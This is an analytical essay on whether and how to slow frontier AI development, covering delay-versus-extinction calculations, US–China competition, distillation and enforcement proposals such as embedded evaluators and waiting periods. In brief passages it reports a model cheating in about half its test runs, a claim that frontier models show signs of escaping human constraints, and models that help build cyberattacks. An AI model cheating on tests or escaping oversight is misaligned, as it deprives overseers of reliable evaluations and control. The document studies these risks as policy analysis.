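About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived, a year's delay would lead to 60 million more deaths, or 0.75% of everyone alive. Extinction would kill all 8 billion. Under that assumption, the delay would reduce expected deaths only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, for example from 5% to less than 4.25%.

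The result depends on two assumptions: that AI would prevent every death, and that only people alive today count. Let *a* be the share of deaths that AI would prevent and *F* the number of future people whose lives extinction would rule out. The break-even reduction in risk for each year of delay is

*a* × 60 million / (8 billion + *F*)

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Future people counted | Break-even cut in extinction risk |
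|---|---|---|
| All | None | 0.75 percentage points |
| A tenth | None | 0.075 points |
| All | 72 billion | 0.075 points |
| A tenth | 72 billion | 0.0075 points |

At the present birth rate, 72 billion people would be born in about 550 years. Someone who expects humanity to last much longer could justify a year's delay with an even smaller reduction in risk. But they would also have to consider other threats to humanity's survival. If nuclear war or an engineered disease has a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and advanced AI would remove that danger, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk from AI by at least 0.1 percentage points to be justified, regardless of how many future people are counted.

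Counting lives also treats all deaths alike, although most people who die are old. Suppose AI cures diseases but does not reverse ageing, so each person it saves gains ten years on average. Extinction would take about 40 years from the average living person. The break-even figure for preventing every death then falls from 0.75 points to about 0.19. If AI also reversed ageing, the figure would remain 0.75 points.

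Whether a delay could reduce the risk enough to be worthwhile depends on how large the risk is. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Under the assumptions least favorable to a delay, a two-year delay has to reduce the risk by 1.5 percentage points, which is 30% of a 5% risk or 15% of a 10% risk. If Amodei is right that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, the delay is worthwhile at either estimate. Someone who puts the risk below 1.5% would have to reject the delay under those assumptions, even if it made AI perfectly safe.

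The same calculation can include lost income. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, more than a year's GDP per head. If advanced AI would add one percentage point to annual growth, a year's delay would leave Americans on average about 1% poorer in each later year than they would otherwise be. That is roughly $850 a year, or $34,000 over 40 years. Cutting the risk of death by 0.34 percentage points would be worth the same amount.

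Jones uses the value of life to estimate how much society should spend on making AI safer. He finds that at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of his scenarios, even when he gives no weight to future generations. By comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in the pandemic to avoid a mortality risk of around 0.3%. His result supports more safety work, which does not always require a delay, although a company that moved chips from capabilities to safety would also slow its capabilities research.

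### Bostrom's risky operation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote one of the first influential books on the dangers of superintelligence, but his latest work on the subject, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), is much less favourable to waiting. In it, he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during an operation but will certainly die without one. He prefers this to the comparison critics often make between AI companies and people playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a successful superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths.

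He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. In that case, launching increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth about 40 years. If AI added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33%. Both figures are arguments against a permanent ban, but they don't show that launching now is better than launching in two years.

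For that question, Bostrom assumes that safety work reduces the risk by a constant fraction each year. The delay that maximises life expectancy is then

ln(*p* × (*m* + *r*) / (*m* − *n*)) / *r*

where *p* is the risk at the start, *r* is the rate at which it falls (0.69 if it halves every year), *m* is the yearly death rate without superintelligence and *n* is the rate with it. If the answer is negative, it is best to launch at once.

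Bostrom sets *m* at 2.5%, since a constant death rate of one in 40 gives a life expectancy of 40 years. This simplifies the mathematics but implies 200 million deaths a year. The real number is less than a third of that, because much of the world's population is young and will die decades from now. For a delay of a few years, the real rate of 0.75% is more appropriate, and it makes waiting look considerably better.

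| Risk at the start | Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay at Bostrom's death rate | Best delay at today's death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | A tenth | None | None |
| 5% | Half | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | A tenth | 8 months | 11 years |
| 20% | Half | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 20% | Nine tenths | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

(The 11-year figure is somewhat too long, because the death rate will rise as the population ages.) The best delay is short if safety work progresses very quickly, because the work is soon finished, and there is no point in waiting if safety work makes hardly any progress. Bostrom finds that the best delay is longest when progress falls between those extremes and the initial risk is high. The best delay therefore depends as much on the pace of safety research as on the danger itself, and the pace is even harder to measure.

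People who care less about the distant future should wait longer to launch superintelligence, unless they expect life with it to be much better as well as longer. The old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain and the least to lose from an early launch. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to dwell on the exact numbers and says that a full judgement would have to include factors he left out. The most important is the interests of future generations. In a 2003 paper, he showed that if those interests count, even very long delays can be worthwhile. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58 and thinks AI might kill him before he reaches 65, calls Bostrom's new position abhorrent in present circumstances.

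Bostrom also thinks a delay would do most good once companies have a system capable of superintelligence but have not yet deployed it. He expects a "safety windfall" at that stage, because researchers could test the real system instead of guessing about it, and use its abilities to speed up their own work. He therefore recommends moving quickly now and pausing at that stage ("swift to harbor, slow to berth") for some months or a few years.

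This is the best version of the argument that faster AI also means faster safety research. Anthropic's agents have beaten human researchers on a well-defined alignment problem, and a halt now would delay better ones. But if AI doubles the speed of both safety and capabilities research, researchers know no more about each new model than they would have at the old pace. Work that depends on people, such as passing laws or deciding whether to trust a test, falls further behind. Amodei also thinks current models already offer plenty to learn from. And Bostrom's plan requires companies to stop at the right moment, which is harder if AI research is largely automated and the last stage takes only weeks.

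### Why great wealth may not be worth the risk

Bostrom's results come almost entirely from longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks what risk of extinction would be worth taking for wealth. In his model, society decides once whether to adopt an AI that might immediately kill everyone but would otherwise raise economic growth from 2% a year to 10%, or make everyone infinitely rich. The acceptable risk depends on γ, which measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value as people consume more.

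| γ | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The table shows the highest acceptable risk in each case. It may seem strange that infinite wealth justifies only a 7.1% risk when γ is 2. In that case, Jones's figures put the well-being of an average American at

7 − 1/*c*

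where *c* is consumption relative to today's. Well-being is 6 now, would be 6.9 with ten times the consumption, and can never exceed 7. Someone whose income would otherwise never change should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of death to go from 6 to 7. But ordinary growth would eventually deliver much of that gain anyway. In Jones's model it is worth half as much as infinite wealth today, so the acceptable risk is one in 14.

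Longer life does not lose its value in the same way, so halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%. The argument for hurrying therefore depends mainly on AI's medical benefits. Someone who expects AI to make people much richer but not much healthier should be very cautious, unless their γ is close to 1.

Jones finds that if people care more about the future, the acceptable risk for infinite wealth falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, caring more about the future raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. It rises because Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it, and refusing it would deprive every later generation of a longer life. In the break-even calculation, counting future people always favours delay, because later generations would still get the technology after a one-year delay.

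Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds that option. A correction the following year showed that the original code had missed some cases in which a pause was the best choice. Houlden's results and Bostrom's suggest that someone who wants superintelligence can rationally prefer to wait for it.

### The jump after a pause

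A pause might also make the eventual transition more dangerous. According to the overhang argument, if companies stop training larger models but chip factories keep working, computing power accumulates. When the pause ends, developers can use all of it at once, and models might improve suddenly instead of gradually. Bostrom adds that society would have missed the chance to adapt to the models in between. In the extreme case, a pause might last until people could run dangerous models on ordinary computers, where no government could control them.

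Earlier estimates in the debate over self-improvement suggest roughly how large the jump would be. If compute triples each year, a two-year pause leaves companies with nine times as much. Tripling software efficiency adds about seven points to Epoch AI's capabilities index. If tripling compute adds as much, the first full-sized training run after the pause would bring a jump of about 14 points, which is about what reasoning models have recently gained in a year. If researchers had kept improving their algorithms during the pause, the jump would be about 28 points, or two years' progress at once.

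Even then, the models would be no more capable than they would have been without the pause. The danger is that evaluators would face two years' worth of new behaviour in a single model. Governments could reduce it by letting companies resume in steps, with tests between them. Chipmakers might also produce less during a pause, since companies that cannot train larger models have less reason to buy chips. The overhang argument is therefore a good reason to avoid a sudden halt followed by an unrestricted restart. It is a much weaker argument against pacing, under which companies continue training and releasing new models.

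### Resilience instead of restraint

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put the effort into resilience instead, which means strengthening the defences around AI so that society can absorb failures and recover. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that because nobody can predict how AI will develop, governments should choose policies that help in many possible futures, as resilience does. For example, an AI model writing an email often cannot distinguish marketing from fraud, so a filter in the recipient's inbox is more reliable protection. They also warn that keeping powerful AI in a few hands creates single points of failure and leaves fewer people able to work on defences.

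The argument for resilience is convincing for many cyberattacks. Hospitals and banks need to fix their software whether attackers use this year's model or next year's, and a slowdown would not fix it for them. Resilience works less well where attackers have a lasting advantage. Fist and Khan give the example of engineered viruses, which could spread before anyone had a vaccine or enough protective equipment. Resilience also assumes that some people would survive to recover, and those who fear a loss of control over AI doubt this.

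Building defences also takes time. If companies cannot patch their systems as fast as models find new flaws, slower progress would make them more resilient. But Bostrom points out that a pause also prolongs the period in which people face the dangers of existing AI without the help of better AI. Slower progress favours defenders only if the first effect is larger than the second, and that may differ between computer security and biology.

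### Preparing to slow down later

Fist and Khan want the United States to take steps now that would make a slowdown possible and do little harm if no slowdown is needed. They do not argue for slowing down immediately. The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), likewise asks for "the option to buy time". Fist and Khan also think good preparation might eventually allow AI to progress faster and spread more widely than it does today.

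Suppose a dangerous acceleration has a one-in-five chance of happening. If it happens, a year's delay would cut the risk of extinction by three percentage points, and otherwise the delay would achieve nothing. Committing to the delay today would gain 0.6 points on average, less than the 0.75 it would lose on the harshest terms. Waiting for evidence and delaying only if the acceleration occurs would gain a net 2.25 points in one case out of five, an average of 0.45. For 8 billion people, that equals 36 million lives. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion from a more elaborate model, in which deciding on the basis of repeated safety tests is better than fixing a date in advance.

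The option to slow down later has value only if people notice when to use it. AISI wrongly expected its hardest test to outlast the models of 2026, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that led METR to conclude that progress had sped up. If the warning comes too late, waiting for proof amounts to not slowing down at all. Preparation can also do harm. Bostrom fears that the machinery needed to enforce a pause could outlive its purpose and make governments more authoritarian, or that a short pause could turn into a permanent ban. He also warns that a pause that comes too early and seems pointless will make people less willing to accept a later one.

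### Where coding gains enter the calculation

Evidence about coding is most useful for deciding when to use such an option. It also helps estimate how much time a slowdown would gain. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has doubled, returning to the old pace would make what now takes a year take two. But the downsides grow with the length of the delay, so the coding evidence is much more useful for estimating how long the delay would be than for judging whether each year of it is worthwhile.

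Coding gains may also bring some dangers forward more than the benefits. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains that a cure or a new industry needs nearly every step in a process to work, while an attacker needs to disrupt only one. An AI that is superhuman at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before it could take a drug through trials. Delaying such a model would therefore harm patients less than Bostrom's calculation implies. However, an attack on a bank is much less serious than extinction, and the same model could help the bank's programmers find the flaw first.

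Even a perfect measurement of AI's effect on research would not tell us the quantities that most affect the calculation: how likely a misaligned superintelligence is to kill everyone, what share of deaths a safe one would prevent, and how quickly safety research would reduce the danger. No measurement could show how much future generations should count. METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic range from 1.3 to 3, while people's estimates of how many deaths AI would prevent could easily differ by a factor of ten, which alone would change the break-even figure tenfold.

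## Rival companies, China and the cost of slowing alone

Even if a delay would save lives when every developer joined in, it could do harm if only the careful ones did. So Step 7, the claim that a slowdown need not let less careful developers take the lead, depends on what rivals do when one company or country slows down.

### Two companies, two games

Axios describes the AI companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose companies A and B must each choose whether to slow down or race. In each cell of the table, the first number is how good the outcome is for A, and the second is how good it is for B.

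| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| A races | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If company B slows, company A gets 4 by slowing and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. A does better by racing either way, and so does B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by slowing. Promising to slow down would not help, because each company would gain by breaking the promise.

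Racing alone is worth 5 only if the company benefits from winning. If it might instead lose control of the AI it builds, racing alone may be worth only 3. A would then prefer to slow if B slowed (4 against 3) and to race if B raced (2 against 1). This is an assurance game, in which each company would slow down if it were sure that the other would. If A thinks that B will slow with probability *p*, slowing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) to A and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so A should slow if *p* is above one half. Being able to check on each other would then matter more to the companies than punishments. It is harder to be sure that everyone will slow when there are more rivals. If A has four and each independently has an 85% chance of slowing, the chance that they all do is only 52%.

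Whether the companies face a prisoner's dilemma depends largely on who would suffer from an accident. Extinction would kill the winner's staff along with everyone else, but a cyberattack would mostly harm outsiders, and the company would bear little of that loss unless it had to compensate them. David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, says the companies already face massive liability if their products enable a damaging attack. He meant this as a criticism of their motives, but if he is right, racing is less attractive than it would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

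The companies' statements fit an assurance game. Anthropic expects that it would slow down if others verifiably did, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Amodei's commitments the same day Amodei made them. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma might say the same things to get its rivals to slow down. Actions are better evidence. Altman says the attack on Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause model training, and OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without waiting for anyone else. These decisions show that a company will accept a short delay to fix its own problems, which is much easier than accepting a year's delay for everyone's benefit.

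The companies also make this choice repeatedly. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, A can slow down for a month, see whether B does the same, and speed up again if B doesn't. This works if A finds out quickly and loses little in the meantime. Automated research would make it riskier, because B could gain several months' worth of progress before A noticed.

### The case for racing

Trump rejected Amodei's proposal within two days. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). He said that the United States leads China and that he wants to keep that lead. He allowed that guardrails were possible but accused "negative forces" of warning about things that would not happen. The next day, he called the warnings a hoax in a phone call with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who took the call on stage at a conference.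 *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Huang also considers the risks overblown. Huang may be right, but Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips that AI companies buy, so a slowdown would probably reduce its sales.

The argument against slowing alone is strongest if AI will determine which country has the most economic and military power. Even a small lead could then be very valuable, and it would be a mistake to give it up to reduce a danger that may not exist. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes Sacks as saying the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts".

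Trump and Sacks are less convincing on the companies' motives. Trump asks when industry leaders ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, while Sacks suspects the AI companies of wanting rules that would protect them from newer rivals. The same rules could hardly bankrupt the companies and protect them. Sacks is right that a company frightened by its own models can slow down without anyone's permission, but a company in either of the games above may still race if it expects its rivals to.

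The administration does not oppose every delay. Garekar reports that in June 2026 it banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could bypass the models' cybersecurity safeguards.

Anthropic accepts part of the case for racing, since it too fears a slowdown that lets the least careful developers catch up. Those developers could be American. In Gray Swan's tests, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of its runs. But an American law could bind every American company, so the argument over slowing alone is mostly about China. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei as writing that if the democracies slow by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

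### Three months behind, or nine

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest recent estimate of the lead. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, and the best of them are Chinese. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests and looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

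The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the model on 4 November, but it has grown by a day every day since and will keep growing until a better open-weight model comes out. Measuring the lag only on release days therefore makes followers look closer than they are on average.

The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months in October 2026. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI had found an average gap of four months in general capability. In July, AISI put the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months. The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, matched a four-month-old American model on narrow tasks but only a seven-month-old one on longer attacks.

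The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months where the questions are public and eight to ten where they are private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, and can choose which results to publish. The earlier Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks the company chose, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). By Raschka's measure, it was 95 days behind.

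Comparing countries gives a larger figure than comparing open and closed models. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds about two months because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. That would make the American lead about nine months, which is probably the most useful estimate for judging a slowdown, because companies use their unreleased models to build the next ones.

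None of these leads is long enough for Amodei's plan if China keeps its present pace. Suppose the lead is six and a half months and American companies slow to half their pace. China draws level after 13 months, by which time the slowdown has delayed American models by six and a half months. If the companies slow to a third of their pace, China draws level after about ten months, and the delay is the same. Even a nine-month lead would allow only a nine-month delay before China caught up, which is less than the year or two Amodei wants. A delay that long would require a longer lead or slower Chinese progress.

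### How much China borrows

If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies might slow too without choosing to, because some of their progress depends on American progress. ChinaTalk compares them to cyclists who ride close behind the leader to avoid the wind. Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). They can also wait for specialised training data to get cheaper, copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, and benefit from stolen secrets.

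To estimate the size of this effect, ChinaTalk starts with figures from the Institute for Progress. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, which by historical trends should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about six and a half months. ChinaTalk concludes that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow so closely.

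The evidence for these figures is thin, although they are consistent with each other. They rely partly on DeepSeek's experiments with distilling its R1 model, and on the assumption that both countries use their chips equally well. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* translated a tenfold advantage in compute into a lead of one to two years, so even converting compute into months is uncertain.

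The evidence that copying takes place is stronger. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic found Alibaba had exchanged 151 million messages with Claude in a campaign aimed at software engineering and other long tasks. Coding agents are particularly easy to learn from because, even if an American company hides a model's reasoning, customers can still see the files it edits and the commands it runs on their machines. A rival can then test whether the copied code works. In ChinaTalk's view, coding is where Chinese companies have borrowed most and are closest to the frontier, so the ability that speeds up AI research may also be among the hardest to keep from rivals.

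Others doubt that distillation matters so much. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), written by someone at the AI company Zyphra, argues that developers mostly use it to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which produces the real leaps. Chinese companies could hire experts at home to write the same data, but copying is cheaper. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* credits K3 to its developer's skill in scaling up known methods with far fewer resources. This counts against distillation as the main explanation for Chinese progress, but less against the idea that Chinese companies are following others, since somebody had to show that the methods worked.

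Copying also leaves followers with plenty of work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) still have to pay for their own experiments despite copying. The leaders can copy the followers too, especially their open-weight models.

The next year should provide a test. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. On 19 November, the United States extended its chip controls to some overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Zhipu's next model is already behind schedule, and someone familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all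 its overseas computing. If Chinese progress slows, it will be hard to tell how much is due to losing chips and how much to losing the outputs of American models.

### Using less compute, or waiting to release

ChinaTalk uses its estimates to consider two ways the United States might slow down without China. In the first, the government limits what companies can use, such as compute or AI that automates research. ChinaTalk expects this to erase much of the American lead, but probably not all of it, because each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last.

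If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, each halving of it removes a little over three. American companies that gave up half their compute would therefore lose about half of a 6.5-month lead. Giving up three quarters would eliminate it, assuming that Chinese companies borrowed as much as before. But if the new chip controls halved the compute available to Chinese companies, American companies could give up half of theirs without changing the ratio.

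A limit on automated research, by contrast, would slow American companies to about 70% of their present pace, if AI caused all of the 1.4-fold acceleration that METR estimated for the whole industry and the limit removed all of it. China would then need almost two years to catch up at its current speed. But AI's acceleration of research could grow. Chinese companies that automated their research while American ones held back would then close the gap much faster, so a limit that looks acceptable today might not stay acceptable for long.

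In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American companies keep building models at full speed but test them for longer before release. If they wait an extra six months, Chinese companies also have to wait six months longer for new models to learn from. The table shows how far behind China would be if this delayed Chinese companies' progress by the full six months or not at all. For simplicity, it assumes that American companies now release models as soon as they finish them.

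| | Behind the best unreleased American model | Behind the best released American model |
|---|---|---|
| No extra wait | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Extra wait costs China nothing | 6.5 months | 0.5 months |
| Extra wait costs China six months | 12.5 months | 6.5 months |

The true American lead stays the same or grows. American companies might lose customers, because in the middle case a Chinese model would be almost as good as anything they sell. ChinaTalk doubts, however, that all the lost revenue would go to Chinese companies.

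As ChinaTalk acknowledges, waiting to release models does not slow the growth of capabilities. Companies could keep using unreleased models to build better ones, which is the main worry in steps 3 to 5. The attack on Hugging Face also happened during testing, so a later release date would not have prevented it. Delaying releases would give hospitals and banks more time to fix their software, but safety researchers would get extra time only with the models already built.

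### When followers stop following

*America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow down alone, suggests that if Chinese progress depends on American progress, slowing American models might slow AI everywhere without a treaty. The essay acknowledges that this is speculation and calls for measuring how much of each foreign model derives from American ones.

The idea is plausible because a follower that only copies can catch up with the leader but not overtake it. If Chinese companies always needed six months to reproduce an American model, they would eventually have to slow to the American pace. The lead would remain six months, but the gap in ability would shrink. At 12 points a year on a capabilities index, six months is a lead of six points, and at half that pace it is three. A smaller gap leaves less room for error if the follower then finds a way to advance on its own.

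Chinese AI companies could catch up through better domestic chips or theft. Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with Huawei to train on its processors, and Paul Triolo, a consultant whom VOA interviewed, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether such systems can sustain long training runs. Release delays also need good security, because a company that keeps a model secret for six months gains little over a rival that steals it in the first week.

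China's other advantages seem less likely to help it overtake America during a slowdown of a year or so. Qian examines the common claims that more electricity, data or talented researchers will let China win. China generates about twice as much electricity as America, but electricity cannot make up for missing chips. Of 100 leading Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

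Qian also doubts that any measurement would satisfy people who fear losing to China. In Washington, several said they would be more comfortable with pacing if American companies had a larger lead, but none could say how large it had to be. If they would always want a larger lead, no lead could justify a slowdown.

Chinese models can be dangerous even if they never overtake American ones. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop cyberattacks, and that it refuses fewer sensitive biology questions than American models do. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. These models would remain available during an American slowdown. A slowdown might delay the next ones, but only if Chinese developers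 depend on American advances.

### What China says

Chinese official sources have recently begun to describe the dangers in terms similar to Amodei's. In November 2026, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. A year earlier, Astral Codex Ten wrote that the Chinese "don't really believe in" superintelligence and planned to follow the United States closely while putting AI to use in factories and weapons. The Qiushi essay makes the claim that they don't believe in superintelligence harder to maintain.

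On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). Neither the essay nor the announcement commits China to slower development. Safety standards can require more tests without limiting models' capabilities, and a party journal can publish serious concerns about a danger while the government decides that falling behind would be worse.

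China has delayed its companies' model releases before. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Sheehan recalls that companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules on generative AI. But most testing since then has covered political and social content, and delaying a release does not stop a company from training its next model.

Some Chinese commentators see the American proposals as a way to keep China behind. Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua as saying that American companies "want others to slow down while they keep running". Global Times is a state-run newspaper, not the government itself. The suspicion is understandable, because Amodei's essay calls for stricter chip controls and for keeping the democracies' lead as large as possible, and Anthropic has separately argued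 for a "commanding lead" by 2028.

This puts Amodei's two aims in tension. A larger lead gives American companies more time to slow down alone, but the measures that create it give China less reason to slow down with them. An agreement that held both countries at the same pace would also keep China in second place. In the assurance game above, suppose that China is company B and that a joint slowdown is worth only 2.5 to it because it would remain behind. It would get 3 by racing while the United States slowed, so it would race, and the United States, expecting this, would race too. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Altman has called for a compact between Washington and Beijing. To attract China, the compact might have to offer something in return, such as access to chips, which would reduce the lead that Amodei wants to preserve.

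## Proposals for slowing down and how they could be enforced

An agreement between Washington and Beijing, or among American companies, needs terms that all parties understand and a way to check that they comply. Step 7 therefore depends on measurement and law as well as on rivalry. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one yet knows what pacing would mean in practice. He expects governments to try it soon, and to choose a flawed version unless someone has worked out a better one.

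### From a six-month pause to an option

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. No leading company announced a pause. Gary Marcus, who criticized METR's time horizons, also signed the letter, so people who doubt the evidence of fast progress may still want a pause.

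Two months later, in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI raised the idea of limiting how much frontier AI could improve each year, which is closer to pacing. It also thought the world would eventually need an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The institute's 2025 statement replaced the six months with a condition, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has a similar aim. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objects, in *Bernie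 Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), that the bill would cover systems people already use. Any list of banned traits has this problem when AI improves faster than Congress legislates.

In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would address automated AI research directly, but legislators would have to decide which work counts as self-improvement. Amodei, in a passage Lifland quotes, points out that companies have for years used AI to write code for filtering data and to make calculations on their chips more efficient. Banning all such work would outlaw much of the ordinary programming at an AI company.

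The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, now more than 1,300, asked only for "the option to buy time". They wanted to prepare the measurements, inspections and agreements needed for a slowdown without committing anyone to begin one. Automated research is central to their case, but they did not specify which limits would restrain it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's September plan would first have each frontier company give outside evaluators, such as METR's staff, roughly the access an employee has. The evaluators would examine training as well as finished models, report incidents, and check whether the company does what it claims. Amodei writes that they can check this "at the level of nuts and bolts" (quoted in The Indian Express). He takes the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Next, companies in democratic countries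 would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, the governments of those countries would seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI followed. Amodei writes that a White House accord on superintelligence has since recommended similar steps for the whole industry. A limit on automated research would be hard to enforce without evaluators inside the company who can see how its researchers use AI, although evaluators do not slow anything down themselves.

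Mowshowitz reports that the companies are already giving evaluators less access than promised, withholding some of what an employee would see to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that written risk assessments would restrain a company determined to get around them. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and keeps a separate one as its own policy.

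In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to make inspection compulsory. Companies would have to assess risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would check models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A regulator could block a model's training or internal use as well as its release. That power matters for automated research because a company can speed up its work with a model it never releases. He had already named automated AI research as one of four areas for compulsory tests in June, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

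The regulator would also stop companies from training or using models beyond certain levels of capability until their safety measures had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he doesn't suggest specific levels. Lifland prefers to cap the compute that companies use for AI research. To enforce a cap, inspectors would have to count chips and check how companies use them. Amodei's thresholds would require tests that can distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, and METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods could do that. But a cap would restrict harmless research as well as dangerous research.

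Lifland supports giving the government power to block models, though he expects its decisions to be contested because the science of risk assessment is immature. His own plan goes much further. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if the talks failed.

### A waiting period for new models

Amodei's most direct response to automated research is a waiting period. For its first 60 to 90 days, a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not help make future frontier models more capable. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Amodei compares the rule to the control rods that keep a nuclear chain reaction under control. Anthropic now applies a 14-day version to itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

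A waiting period has more effect as research speeds up. If a company trains a new frontier model every six months, a 14-day wait keeps the newest one out of capabilities research about 8% of the time. If it trains one every month, the wait covers almost half the time.

The wait also limits how fast AI can improve itself. In the earlier example of runaway growth, each doubling of software efficiency took less time than the last, until efficiency became infinite. Suppose each doubling requires a new model, and training it and waiting to use it together take at least three months. The doubling time would shrink to three months and stay there. Efficiency would still grow sixteenfold a year, but it would not become infinite.

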